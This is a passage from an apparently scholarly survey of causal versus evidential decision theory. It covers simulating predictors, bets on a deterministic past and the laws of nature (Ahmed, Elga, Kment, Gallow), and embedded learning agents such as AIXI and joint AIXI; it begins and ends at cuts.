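If the predictor instead ran a single simulation and poisoned the wine only if the simulated agent drank, the dependence function would be continuous. The best policy would then be to drink with probability 1/202, and CDT with thirding would permit this. So the trouble arises only with predictors who react to an arbitrarily small probability of drinking. A predictor who can read a program's code might be able to do that, but watching a finite number of simulations isn't enough.

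Cooper and colleagues also need the agent and its simulations to randomise independently. Suppose you can pay $1 for one of two closed boxes, or decline. A predictor has run one simulation of you and put $3 in a box that the simulation didn't take. If you and the simulation toss separate coins, choosing a box at random gains you 50 cents on average. If your coins always land the same way, every box you buy is empty, so you should decline. But whatever a causal agent thinks the simulation did, it believes that one of the boxes is at least 50% likely to contain $3. If it is real, it wants to buy that box, and if it is the simulation and expects the real agent to decline, its choice makes no difference. It therefore buys a box, whereas an evidential agent declines.

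### Are the beliefs justified?

Cooper and colleagues were explicitly looking for beliefs that would support good policies, so they may have chosen these beliefs to produce the right verdict. However, they don't allow self-locating beliefs to depend on the agent's utilities. Dorothea's credence of 6/7 would be the same if the prison terms were different, and if Theodora really did run the simulations, that credence would follow from ordinary thirding. This constraint still leaves a great deal of freedom. The predictor who is right three times in four is compatible with credences of 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, and her record alone doesn't determine which is correct. That freedom is a reason to doubt that the credences describe the agent's actual situation.

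To form these beliefs, the causal agent also has to know the dependence function, which describes what its policy indicates about the rest of the world. An evidential agent uses the same information, but the causal agent must then turn it into a belief about where it is.

Another objection is that many predictors don't simulate anyone. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor is right 80% of the time, perhaps by using church membership lists, library records, bowling scores or what people order in restaurants. EDT recommends one-boxing, which has an expected value of $800,000, compared with $201,000 for taking both boxes. Neal thinks you should take both, because nothing you do now changes your library record. He holds that CDT is right about both this predictor and a simulating one, and that one-boxing seems attractive mainly because people imagine a nearly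 perfect predictor without asking how she makes her predictions.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that you should perhaps identify with the prediction even if the predictor doesn't simulate you. They say that whether something counts as you may depend only on its behaviour or function, and an accurate prediction always does what you do. This seems plausible for a machine that works through the same decision by another method, but much less so for a bowling score. The suggestion may also apply too widely. In a standard problem for EDT, a lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke, although smoking itself is harmless. If your choice is evidence about the lesion, then the lesion is a dependant by their definition. A causal agent that followed this method would have to act as though it might be its own lesion, and could refuse to smoke for that reason. Counting only dependants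 that reason would avoid this, but CDT would then recommend taking both boxes in Neal's town, and its advice would no longer match the ex ante optimal policy.

It isn't clear that anyone could simulate a human being well enough. Neal points out that quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. He thinks a close simulation is probably possible in principle, but that some people's simulations would often choose differently from the people themselves. One reply in the comments on Aaronson's post is that the predictor needs only the probabilities of your choices, but she would still have to learn enough about your brain to calculate them. Copying a computer program is much easier, but Neal wonders whether a program and its duplicate in identical surroundings would be two conscious beings or one. If there is only one, the credence *s* may have no clear meaning, as it may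 have none for Soares's twins.

An agent may also have evidence that it isn't simulated. Suppose a predictor who never lies tells you that you are real. Then *s* is 0, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. But she can't have told her simulation of you the same thing, because it would have been false. A causal agent in the simulation, having heard nothing, would have taken one box, so the opaque box is full, you leave with $1,001,000, and her prediction was wrong. To predict causal agents accurately, she would have to lie to the simulation by telling it that it is real, and then hearing the same announcement would give you no evidence that you are real. So an accurate predictor who relies on simulation can't give a causal agent trustworthy evidence that it is real.

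The objection is stronger when agents depend on each other merely because they are alike. Cooper and colleagues consider twins with differently coloured shoes. If Dorothea's shoes are red and she gives no credence to being anyone in blue shoes, she should defect according to CDT. They therefore allow an agent to give credence to positions that would naturally come with different observations, partly because a dependant might simulate the agent with the agent's own observations. If Theodora wonders what her sister will do, she may well picture her in red shoes. But if the sisters reason alike and neither thinks about the other, there is no simulation in red shoes that Dorothea could be. She will then defect if she follows CDT and trusts what she sees, whereas if she follows evidential decision theory she can trust what she sees and still cooperate, provided that her choice remains good enough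 evidence of her sister's.

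## Bets on the past and on the laws of nature

CDT can also run into difficulty when the agent, unlike Dorothea, knows exactly what her act is and there are no copies or predictors. If physics is deterministic, the state of the world long ago and the laws of nature together determine what the agent does now. If she had acted otherwise, either that past state or those laws would have been different, and a causal decision theorist has to decide which.

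### A bet that nobody can win

*Causal Decision Theory is false* (Ahmed 2010) turns this question into a bet. Billy offers Suzie a choice of two bets on a proposition P. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that Suzie now lowers her hand. Suzie knows the content of P and believes in determinism.

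| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | +$1 | −$10 |

Let *c* be Suzie's credence in P before she chooses. Nothing she does now affects the world of 10 million BC or the laws, so CDT holds *c* fixed. Bet 1 is worth 10c − (1 − c) = 11c − 1 and Bet 2 is worth c − 10(1 − c) = 11c − 10. Bet 1 is therefore better by $9 for every value of *c*.

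But if Suzie raises her hand, the past and the laws can't have determined that she would lower it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers her hand, P is true and she wins $1. An evidential agent who is certain of determinism values Bet 1 at −1 and Bet 2 at +1, so she takes Bet 2. Kment agrees with this choice in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, and says that Bet 1 is like a bet that you are not taking that very bet.

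A causalist can reply, as two-boxers do in Newcomb's problem, that the people who win $1 had a better opportunity than the people who lose $1, and would have won $10 if they had taken Bet 1. This reply is less convincing here, because nobody can win Bet 1 without breaking a law of nature, whereas someone who takes both boxes might get $1,001,000 if the predictor makes a mistake.

Bet 1 always loses $1, even if physics is indeterministic, because P is false whenever Suzie raises her hand. When she lowers her hand, P is true only if the past and the laws determined that she would. If she gives this a probability of *d*, Bet 2's expected value under EDT is 11*d* − 10 dollars, so EDT recommends Bet 2 when *d* exceeds 9/11, or about 82%.

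### Either the past or the laws

Ahmed relies on Lewis's account of what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Suppose Nixon didn't press the button on his washing machine. To find out what would have happened if he had, we imagine a world like ours until shortly before that moment. Then a "small miracle" occurs, such as the firing of one extra neuron, and he presses the button, after which everything follows our laws again. The distant past is the same in both worlds, so P would have had the same truth value whichever way Suzie moved her hand. The imagined act no longer follows from its causes, as with Pearl's do-operator.

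Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, explains why a comfortable alternative is hard to find. It seems true that if you had chosen differently, nothing would have broken a law of nature. It also seems true that if you had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. But under determinism the laws and the initial conditions entail your actual choice. If we can combine the two statements, it follows that if you had chosen differently, you would have made the same choice.

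Lewis gives up the first statement. Gallow finds this hard to accept, because it implies that our best theories of physics would have been false if you had merely decided not to read his paper. Cian Dorr gives up the second, so that a different choice would have required different initial conditions, though the differences could be as tiny as a slightly different arrangement of atoms. Schwarz (2014), in *Decision-making under determinism*, traces the problem to the fact that things outside our control can together entail something within our control. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, notes that it is easy to turn this problem into counterexamples to CDT.

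One of these counterexamples, also Ahmed's, works against Lewis's choice. A scientist who is almost certain that a deterministic theory L is true has to end a paper by endorsing or denying L, and she cares only about being right. Clearly she should endorse it, but *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* shows, step by step, how CDT comes to permit her to deny it.

Suppose L is true and she is going to endorse it. She will be right, but she would also have been right if she had denied it, because there would then have been a small miracle and L would have been false. Now suppose L is true and she is going to deny it. She will be wrong, but she would also have been wrong if she had endorsed it, because there would again have been a miracle and L would have been false. Her choice therefore makes a difference only if L is in fact false, and then she should deny it. If being right is worth 1, she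 is 99% sure of L, and a false L would have been false whatever she wrote, then denying L is better by 0.01.

In Gallow's version, which has higher stakes, you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing ever breaks them. Bet *a* pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet *b* pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. If you take *a*, you get $10, but taking *b* would have involved a miracle and paid $11. If you take *b*, you get $1, but taking *a* would have involved a miracle and paid nothing. CDT therefore recommends *b*, although everyone who takes *b* gets $1 and everyone who takes *a* gets $10. EDT recommends *a*. It also recommends that the scientist endorse L, provided her choice is no evidence about whether L is true.

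Letting the past vary, as Dorr does, gives the right answer in both of Ahmed's cases. If Suzie had raised her hand, the world in 10 million BC would have been slightly different and P would have been false. The scientist's theory would have been true whatever she wrote.

Kment shows that a small change to the bet brings the problem back. His new proposition is that the laws, together with the universe's actual state at noon yesterday, determine that you lower your hand. The payoffs are the same as Suzie's. On Dorr's view, the laws would have been the same whichever way you moved your hand, and the proposition refers to yesterday's actual state, so its truth value would have been the same too. Bet 1 therefore dominates again, and again it always loses. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* makes the same point with a second scientist, who has excellent evidence that the universe was once in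 a certain state. On Dorr's view, CDT permits her to deny that it was, for the same reason that Lewis's view let her colleague deny L. Ahmed has a different complaint, which Schwarz reports in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, that the dependence of the past on the present to which this reply appeals isn't causal.

### Elga's proof

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no rule for imagining a different act can deliver what most causal decision theorists want in two simple cases. His proof covers every theory that values an act by its expected utility on the supposition that one performs it. Any method of supposing is allowed, as long as the resulting probabilities are consistent and give the act probability 1. These theories include EDT and the versions of CDT that Lewis, Skyrms and Stalnaker proposed.

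In both cases you can raise your hand or keep it down, and you think a deterministic theory D is more likely true than false. In the first case, raising your hand endorses D, keeping it down denies D, and you care only about being right. Elga thinks it is obvious that you should raise your hand.

In the second case, H is the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, combined with D, entails that you raise your hand now. The truth of H is worth a large amount M to you, and keeping your hand down is worth a small amount T.

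| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | M | 0 |
| Keep hand down | M + T | T |

This is the payoff table of Newcomb's problem, with H in place of the full box. You can't affect the state of the world in 1900, so a causal decision theorist should say you ought to keep your hand down.

Let P↑ be your probabilities supposing that you raise your hand, and P↓ your probabilities supposing that you keep it down. The proof then has four steps.

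1. If D is true and you raise your hand, H must be true. So P↑(D) ≤ P↑(H).
2. In the second case, keeping your hand down has to be better however small T is compared with M. So P↑(H) ≤ P↓(H).
3. If H is true and you keep your hand down, D must be false. So P↓(H) ≤ P↓(not D).
4. In the first case, raising your hand has to be better. So P↓(not D) < P↑(D).

Together, these steps imply that P↑(D) is less than itself, which is impossible.

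Elga also proves that you can't keep the probabilities of both D and H fixed across the two acts if D is more likely than not. For example, if D has probability 0.9 whichever act you suppose, then H has a probability of at least 0.9 supposing you raise your hand and at most 0.1 supposing you don't. So a causal decision theorist can't hold fixed everything beyond the agent's influence here with one set of ordinary probabilities.

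EDT rejects step 2. If M is large enough compared with T, EDT recommends raising your hand in both cases, because a raised hand is good evidence that H is true. Elga, a causal decision theorist, finds all three assumptions attractive (the two verdicts and the general form of the theory) and doesn't choose which to give up.

### A decision as a small difference in the brain

The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer offer a physical reason for letting the past vary. Their account uses statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of large systems by assigning probabilities to the arrangements of their particles. They treat a decision as a small difference in the agent's brain and hold the large-scale state of the rest of the present world fixed. They calculate what probably came before the decision and what will probably follow it from the laws of nature, a probability distribution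 over microscopic states and the assumption that the universe began in a state of very low entropy.

A small difference in a brain can greatly change the probable future, since it may determine whether someone presses a button. It usually makes little difference to the probable large-scale past, because the rest of the world still contains the same photographs, footprints and memories. But the microscopic past would have to be different, since under determinism a different decision needs different microscopic causes. Elga notes that a decision theory based on this account would keep the laws fixed but not the past, and would therefore reject step 2. Its defenders could add that this hardly matters, because only someone with very eccentric values cares about a proposition like H.

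Mathias Frisch objects that the account gives agents too much influence over the past. A decision can be a good sign of an earlier event that has left no other trace. The account then counts the earlier event as depending on the decision, even if it was an ordinary event and not just an arrangement of atoms. The objection seems hard to avoid, because the account calculates what a decision indicates given the large-scale state of everything else. It agrees with our usual view of causation only if the rest of the world contains enough records to make the decision uninformative about the past.

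### Ignoring wins that would break a law

Another response is to deny that Suzie faces a decision. The philosopher James Joyce argues that whatever an agent does in such a case, she couldn't have done otherwise and so couldn't have done better. He still allows for some decisions under determinism. When deciding whether to take an umbrella, you can describe the possibilities as rain and no rain, neither of which settles what you do. Suzie can't describe her possibilities in a way that leaves her act open, because her winnings depend on what determines it.

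Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, reply that people in such cases can still need advice. Suppose three hypotheses are possible, and each determines what you do:

| | Hypothesis 1 (determines B) | Hypothesis 2 (determines A) | Hypothesis 3 (determines A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0 | −100 | 200 |
| Option B | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Barbara is practically certain of hypothesis 2 and Ian of hypothesis 3, so surely she should choose B and he should choose A. Telling them both that nothing can be said for either option would ignore their disagreement about the world.

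Sandgren and Williamson propose Selective Causal Decision Theory. For each option, the agent first rules out the hypotheses under which taking that option would certainly break a law of nature. She then rescales the probabilities of the remaining hypotheses so that they add up to 1, and calculates the causal expected utility as usual. In Suzie's problem, this rules out a win on Bet 1 and a loss on Bet 2. Bet 1 then has an expected utility of −1 and Bet 2 has +1, so she should take Bet 2.

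In their example, Simone is 99% sure of a proposition about the past. A bet on it would win her a car worth $10,000 if it is true and lose her $10 if it is false. But she knows that if the proposition is true, it determines that she won't bet. Ordinary CDT initially values betting at 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = $9,899.90. The selective theory values it at −$10, because she could win the car only by breaking a law.

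In another of their cases, the agent has three options, and each of three hypotheses rules out a different one. The first option pays 100, but only under the hypothesis that rules it out. Each of the others pays 10 under either hypothesis that permits it. If the hypotheses are equally likely, CDT initially values the first option at about 33 and the others at about 7. The selective theory values the first at 0 and the others at 10. Joyce's response doesn't help, because the agent has two options whichever hypothesis is true.

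Sandgren and Williamson say that they exclude an outcome because trying to bring it about would be futile, not because of what the act indicates. This is their reply to the suspicion that their theory is a version of EDT, which might arise because an option is conclusive evidence against any hypothesis that rules it out. Unlike EDT, their theory recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Even someone who believes in determinism usually doesn't know which combination of choice and prediction would break a law, so she excludes none of them.

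The advice is harder to settle when the agent is almost certain, say 99% confident, that each hypothesis determines her choice. If the selective theory requires certainty, it excludes nothing and she should take Bet 1. If high confidence is enough, she should take Bet 2. Sandgren and Williamson leave open which reading is right. They point out that a drop from certainty to 99% can make an impossible win possible, which might justify a sudden change in the advice. Even at 99%, though, she will almost certainly lose if she takes Bet 1.

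### Keeping both the past and the laws

The selective theory isn't meant to deal with the scientist's choice by itself. It relies for that on *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, which suggests two ways to keep the laws fixed without changing the past.

The first uses impossible worlds. To work out what would have happened if the scientist had denied L, we imagine a situation with the actual past and laws in which she still does what they rule out. This situation is contradictory, but only locally. We don't also imagine that she both endorses and denies L, or that two and two make five. Endorsing L would then have been right if L is true and wrong if it isn't, so she should endorse it. This also avoids Elga's proof. Step 1 fails because D can now be true and your hand raised even though H is false.

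On the second reading, the scientist is betting on the laws of the actual world. If she had denied L, the laws might have been different, but L would still have been true of *this* world, so her denial would have been wrong. This reading seems natural, since physicists who argue about the laws are arguing about our world. An opponent could stipulate that the bet instead concerns the laws of whatever world would have resulted. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* answers that such a bet isn't a genuine decision, because the agent's choice would then affect which dependency hypothesis is true.

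Keeping both the past and the laws fixed doesn't help Suzie. P depends only on the past and the actual laws, so P would stay fixed too, and Bet 1 would still be better by $9. The paper's argument therefore needs the selective theory for her bet and the law-abiding theory for the scientist's.

Gallow also wants to keep both, but without impossible worlds. He says that if you had chosen differently, the laws would have held, and that the initial conditions would have been the same, but that we can't infer that both would have been true together. Schwarz, in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, explains how this works. One correct causal model contains your act and a variable for whether anything breaks the laws. Another contains your act and the initial conditions. In each, changing your act doesn't change the other variable. But no correct model can contain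 all three variables, because the variables in a model must be able to take any combination of values, and unbroken laws with the actual initial conditions allow only one act.

Schwarz raises eleven objections to this proposal. One is that it should be possible to combine two partial models of the world's causal structure if both are correct. Another is that Gallow's theory recommends a bet that the laws hold and a separate bet that the initial conditions were as you believe, but oddly recommends nothing about a single bet whose payoff depends on both.

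A third objection uses a vaguer variable for the laws, one that gives their form but leaves open a number in it. Suppose the number could be 0 or 1 and is in fact 1. The initial conditions and the form of the laws don't settle what you do without the number, so a model may contain variables for the initial conditions, the form and your act. You decline to bet that some well-known past event never happened. If the number had been 0, the event wouldn't have happened and you would have made the bet. If we keep the initial conditions and the form of the laws fixed and change your act, the number has to be 0. So if you had bet that the event never happened, it never would have happened.

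Gallow could exclude such variables as too unnatural, and in a reply to Schwarz he allows that there may be some restriction of this kind. Schwarz, discussing another gerrymandered variable, worries that a restriction strict enough to exclude the bad variables would also exclude the variable for whether anything breaks the laws of nature.

### Laws as predictors

Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* answers Elga by treating the laws of nature as a predictor. You are very confident that the laws are D, but you don't know the exact state of the world in 1900, so you don't know what D predicts you will do. As you become more confident that you will raise your hand, you become more confident that D predicted it.

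In Fusco's example of this, you live in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor left $10 in Hoboken if she expected you to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go. If you start out 75% confident that you will stay, and equally confident that she predicted this, the expected value under CDT is $7.50 for staying and $3.75 for going. But if you get on the bus, you become more confident that the money is in Secaucus, and by the time you arrive, going looks better. Under Skyrms's theory of deliberation, in which an agent gradually shifts towards whatever currently looks better, you would stay in Hoboken. Fusco permits either choice, because both are ratifiable.

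Elga's proof assumes you have the same credences in both of his cases. Fusco thinks the different prizes will lead you to different credences by the time you act. In the first case you become confident that you will raise your hand, and in the second that you won't. Steps 2 and 4 then concern different probabilities, so the contradiction disappears. If somebody offers you both sets of prizes at once, the payoffs are added together and you face a new decision problem. Suppose you get $1,000 for keeping your hand down and $2,000 for being right about D. Keeping your hand down no longer dominates, and Fusco sees nothing in CDT that forbids raising it.

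A change of credences is probably not enough. Elga's argument that H and D can't both stay fixed applies to any credences that make D more likely than not, including the ones you reach by deliberating. If imagining a different act never changes the probability of H, then P↑(H) equals P↓(H), and steps 1 and 3 make denying D at least as good as endorsing it, however sure you have become that you will raise your hand. If instead imagining a different act never changes the probability of D, then H is likely if you raise your hand and unlikely if you don't, so when M is large you should raise your hand in the second case as well.

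Fusco therefore seems to need a method of supposing that keeps different things fixed in the two cases if she is to get both verdicts. She deliberately says little about how supposing works, and takes no position on whether a different act would have required different laws or a different past. Elga considers a theory whose method varies with context, and notes that it would need a rule for choices that combine the two cases. Deliberation wouldn't change what CDT recommends to Suzie either, since Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever her final credence in P.

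### What EDT pays, and a compromise

EDT handles Suzie's bet and the scientist's choice without requiring a decision about what to hold fixed. But it also recommends giving up money for good news about a past that nobody can change. Suppose that in Elga's second case you are 90% sure of D whatever you do, and the truth of H is worth $1,000,000 to you. Your credence in H is then at least 80 percentage points higher conditional on raising your hand than on keeping it down. An evidential agent would therefore raise its hand even if offered $799,000 to keep it down, to have better evidence about the state of the world in 1900. One-boxers and two-boxers will disagree about this for the same reasons as in Newcomb's problem.

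Kment tries to keep EDT's answer to Suzie's problem without accepting EDT's answers in every case. He first argues that causal decision theorists have misdescribed what matters. Suppose you and Mary each have a button, and the world will improve tomorrow if either of you presses. You know that Mary will press hers later today. If you press first, you will cause the improvement, but it would have happened anyway, so you have no reason to press. Kment thinks you should ask which option is best given all the facts that your decision doesn't causally affect.

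The unaffected facts may determine what you do, in which case only one option is compatible with them. Kment therefore assesses each option on the assumption that it is compatible with them. In practice, this means you should reason evidentially on the assumption that the unaffected facts determine your act, and causally on the assumption that they don't. You then take an average of the two results, weighted according to how likely you think each assumption is. Suzie is certain that the past and the laws determine her act, so she reasons evidentially and takes Bet 2.

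This compromise has consequences for Newcomb's problem. In Kment's version the predictor is 99% reliable, and EDT values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. Let *d* be your credence that unaffected facts determine your choice. If the weights are simply *d* and 1 − *d*, and the predictor is equally reliable either way, one-boxing is better by

979,000d − 1,000(1 − d)

which is positive when *d* exceeds 1/980, or about 0.1%. Anyone who takes determinism at all seriously would then have to take one box. Kment accepts that his theory disagrees with orthodox CDT about some versions of Newcomb's problem, and argues that the dominance reasoning behind two-boxing needs a restriction. But many people became causal decision theorists because they found that reasoning convincing.

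Kment's theory also depends on which facts a decision leaves unaffected, and a list of possible worlds isn't enough to determine them. Under determinism, the laws combined with a complete description of yesterday are true in exactly the same possible worlds as the laws combined with a complete description of tomorrow. Kment counts the first combination as unaffected by your decision, but not the second, because your decision may affect part of tomorrow. He therefore has to distinguish between propositions that are true in all the same worlds. An evidential agent doesn't need this distinction, because it gives the two propositions the same probability conditional on any act.

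## A learning agent inside its own environment

Suzie had to decide which facts to hold fixed, but she already knew which hand was hers. A machine that learns about its world from data may have to work out which physical events are its own acts. This problem does not arise in the best-known formal model of such a learner, because the notation marks in advance which symbols are the agent's actions.

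### Actions as inputs

The model is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run. It takes turns with an environment, sending an action and receiving a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its aim is to collect as much reward as possible. Its hypotheses about the environment are computer programs that read actions and print percepts. A program *q* that is ℓ(q) bits long starts with weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so simpler environments count for more. Up to a constant factor, the probability of percepts e₁…eₘ when the agent performs actions a₁…aₘ is

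Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

summed over the programs that print e₁…eₘ on reading a₁…aₘ. Programs drop out when they contradict the percepts so far. AIXI then takes the first step of whichever plan brings the most reward on average over the programs that remain.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) class AIXI as a dualistic model, one that puts the agent outside its environment, and compare it to someone playing a video game. The input channel is AIXI's act bridge. A hypothesis doesn't have to explain where the actions come from and gives them no probability, so an action by itself is never evidence for or against a hypothesis, and the causal and evidential calculations agree. The drawback is that AIXI can't represent a world that contains it because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, AIXI is uncomputable and its environments are all computable.

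### A probability for every transcript

An agent that is part of its world needs hypotheses that cover its own behaviour. AIXI's hypotheses give the probabilities of percepts for each sequence of actions, but they assign no probabilities to the actions. A joint distribution assigns a probability to every complete transcript a₁e₁a₂e₂… of actions and percepts, so it predicts what the agent will do as well as what it will see. If two joint hypotheses assign different probabilities to an action, performing it is evidence for the one that assigned the higher probability.

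Everitt and colleagues extend their one-shot model in this way. A hidden state *s*, settled at the start, can influence every later action and percept, and the probability of a state together with a transcript is

P(s) · P(a₁ | s) · P(e₁ | s, a₁) · P(a₂ | s, a₁e₁) · P(e₂ | s, a₁e₁a₂) · …

In the simplest example from Everitt and colleagues, half of all agents carry a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. When handed a kitten, an infected agent pets it with probability 0.8 and a healthy one with probability 0.2. Petting adds 1 to the agent's utility, and the illness subtracts 10 whether or not the agent pets the kitten. An evidential agent puts the probability of infection at 0.8 if it pets the kitten and 0.2 if it doesn't, so it values petting at −7 and not petting at −2, and doesn't pet. A causal agent keeps the probability at 0.5 for both options, values them at −4 and −5, and pets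 the kitten. Everitt and colleagues think CDT is right about the kitten and EDT is right about Newcomb's problem, so they accept neither theory as the final answer.

The disagreement depends on the hidden state. Suppose a modeller leaves it out and has illness depend directly on the action, with probability 0.8 after petting and 0.2 otherwise. Every transcript is as probable as before, and the evidential values stay the same. But the causal agent now also values petting at −7 and not petting at −2, because in this model petting causes illness. An agent that had learned only the statistics of its own transcripts couldn't tell the two models apart. So marking which events are actions doesn't remove CDT's need for a causal graph, and Everitt and colleagues leave open how to decide what belongs in the hidden state.

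For EDT, Everitt and colleagues also require the agent's model to give every action positive probability in every hidden state, after any history that the state allows. Otherwise the agent couldn't work out what would follow an action it was certain not to take, because a probability conditional on an event with zero probability is undefined. But their agents follow deterministic policies, so an agent's model of itself is never quite accurate. The do-operator doesn't need the positive-probability assumption for the action under consideration, because it drops that action's probability instead of dividing by it.

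### Planning several steps ahead

An agent with several decisions to make can treat more or less of its own future as evidence. Sequential CDT predicts the next percept by weighting the hidden states *s* by P(s | h), where *h* is the history so far. Action-evidential decision theory also conditions on the next action, and policy-evidential decision theory conditions on the agent's whole plan. There is only one causal version, because intervening on later actions as well would not change the prediction of the next percept.

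Planning ahead lets a causal agent commit to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. Signing causes the predictor to expect one-boxing, so the causal agent signs and expects $700,000 instead of $501,000. Both kinds of evidential agent refuse the contract because they expect $990,000 without it.

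The two versions of EDT give different answers in a second kitten problem. The agent may first visit a doctor, which cures any infection but reduces the agent's payoff by 4. If it doesn't go, a healthy agent always meets a kitten, while an infected one meets a kitten one time in five and otherwise falls ill immediately. Petting has the same probabilities and value as before.

Skipping the doctor is no evidence of infection, so an action-evidential agent expects to fall ill at once with probability 2/5 and to meet a kitten with probability 3/5. In the second case it won't pet the kitten, which leaves only a 1/21 probability of infection. Skipping the doctor is therefore worth

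2/5 · (−10) + 3/5 · (−10/21) = −30/7

or about −4.29, and the agent goes to the doctor. A policy-evidential agent conditions from the start on not petting the kitten. This lowers the probability of falling ill at once to 10/31 and raises the value of skipping the doctor to −110/31, about −3.55, so the agent stays at home.

| Theory | Skip the doctor | See the doctor | If it meets a kitten |
|---|---|---|---|
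| Sequential CDT | −4.40 | −4 | Pets it |
| Action-evidential | −4.29 | −4 | Doesn't pet it |
| Policy-evidential | −3.55 | −4 | Doesn't pet it |

The policy-evidential figure depends on how often an agent that falls ill at once answers "no" in its second action, even though that action does nothing. In the model, it answers "no" half the time. If it did so 90% of the time, planning to skip the doctor and always answer "no" would be worth about −4.9. Planning to skip the doctor and answer "yes" if ill would be worth about −1.3, because so few ill agents answer "yes". The agent could thus make illness look less likely by planning a meaningless reply. Everitt and colleagues considered whether an agent might make bad percepts look unlikely by planning improbable actions after them. They answered that such plans mostly fail, since the improbable action usually isn't the best one when the time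 comes. An action with no effect is an exception, because every reply is equally good.

Sequential CDT has its own problem, which arises because all three kinds of agent treat past actions as evidence. If the symptoms in the single-kitten example appear one step later, after an idle action, the causal agent has to predict that later percept to value petting. Its formula uses the belief it will hold after petting, that it is infected with probability 0.8. The agent therefore values petting at −7 and not petting at −2, just as an evidential agent does. A causalist would presumably want the agent to keep ignoring the evidence a planned action provides until the plan is over.

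### Joint AIXI and the copying environment

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, make the corresponding change to AIXI. Their *joint AIXI* applies the universal mixture to whole transcripts of actions and percepts. When it considers action *a* after history *h*, a hypothesis ν with initial weight w(ν) has weight

w(ν) · ν(h, a) / ξ(h, a)

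where ξ is the mixture of all the hypotheses. A hypothesis gains weight if it made the action likely. Joint AIXI therefore behaves roughly like an action-evidential agent. It plans ahead, but doesn't treat the later actions in its plan as evidence about the next percept.

This makes learning harder. Suppose an environment copies each action as its reward, giving 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0. AIXI's mixture learns this rule whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the joint mixture may not. For some infinite sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the correct next percept does not converge to 1, and the probability it assigns to the whole run of correct copies falls to zero. A person would notice the copying almost immediately, but the joint mixture has to predict the actions as well as the rewards, and no program could generate these sequences of actions.

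The failure arises because some programs in the mixture stop printing, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. If we rescale them at every step to add up to 1, the mixture learns any deterministic environment in its class that keeps responding whatever actions the agent takes. The probability missing from the correct copy had therefore gone to the transcript breaking off, not to the wrong reward. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is still open.

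It is also unclear how much the negative result matters in practice. The proof lets an adversary pick the actions, but a working joint AIXI would pick its own, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would ever pick actions like the adversary's. The usual guarantees don't help, because joint AIXI's policy is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses and so lies outside its hypothesis class.

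They also mention a compromise that first turns each joint hypothesis into a table of responses, then mixes the tables and updates their weights on percepts alone. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives any run of percepts at least as much probability as either AIXI's mixture or joint AIXI's does.

### Universes that include the agent

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use the term *universe* for a joint hypothesis about an agent and its environment. Their embedded Bayesian agent keeps a mixture of universes and updates it on both actions and percepts. The mixture gives the agent a self-model, which predicts its next action, and an environment model, which predicts the percept that would follow each action. The agent chooses by action-evidential decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues prefer this to CDT partly because it lets similar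 agents cooperate, and partly because today's large predictive models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions. In the causal alternative they describe, the agent would update its beliefs about universes on percepts only, which would also prevent the problem with delayed symptoms.

To avoid joint AIXI's difficulty, Meulemans and colleagues assume that the agent's mixture of hypotheses gives some weight to the actual universe, including the agent's own policy. The agent's predictions about its environment and itself then converge to the truth. This assumption is hard to satisfy because the policy depends on the mixture. If we add the agent's policy to the hypotheses, the mixture changes, and the policy may change with it. One solution lets programs consult an oracle that answers questions about programs with access to the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues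 extend this construction to their agents and develop an alternative, a universal predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can use.

Every action must also have positive probability, and including one completely random universe is enough to ensure this. But the convergence theorem covers only actions that the agent takes, so the random universe may determine what the agent believes about the actions it doesn't take.

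Suppose the agent repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, with the earlier payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 2, and considers only the current round. It gives probability 0.9 to a universe in which both players always defect, and 0.1 to one in which each tosses a separate coin. If it cooperates, it must be in the coin-tossing universe, so it expects the copy to cooperate half the time, and its expected payoff is 1.5. If it defects, its expected payoff is about 2.08. The agent and its copy therefore both defect, and the agent's predictions become increasingly accurate, but it never discovers that the copy would have cooperated if the agent had.

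The result changes if the agent assigns a probability of only 0.8 to universal defection, and 0.1 to a universe in which a single coin flip determines both players' moves. Cooperating in the first round is then worth 2.25, while defecting is still worth about 2.08. Meulemans and colleagues give a reason to expect such universes to have substantial weight under a prior that favours short programs: two similar agents take less code to describe than two unrelated ones. They prove that under such a prior an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. Their agent can therefore cooperate with its copy, but whether it does depends on how it explains an action that it rarely or never performs.

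### Taking the marks away

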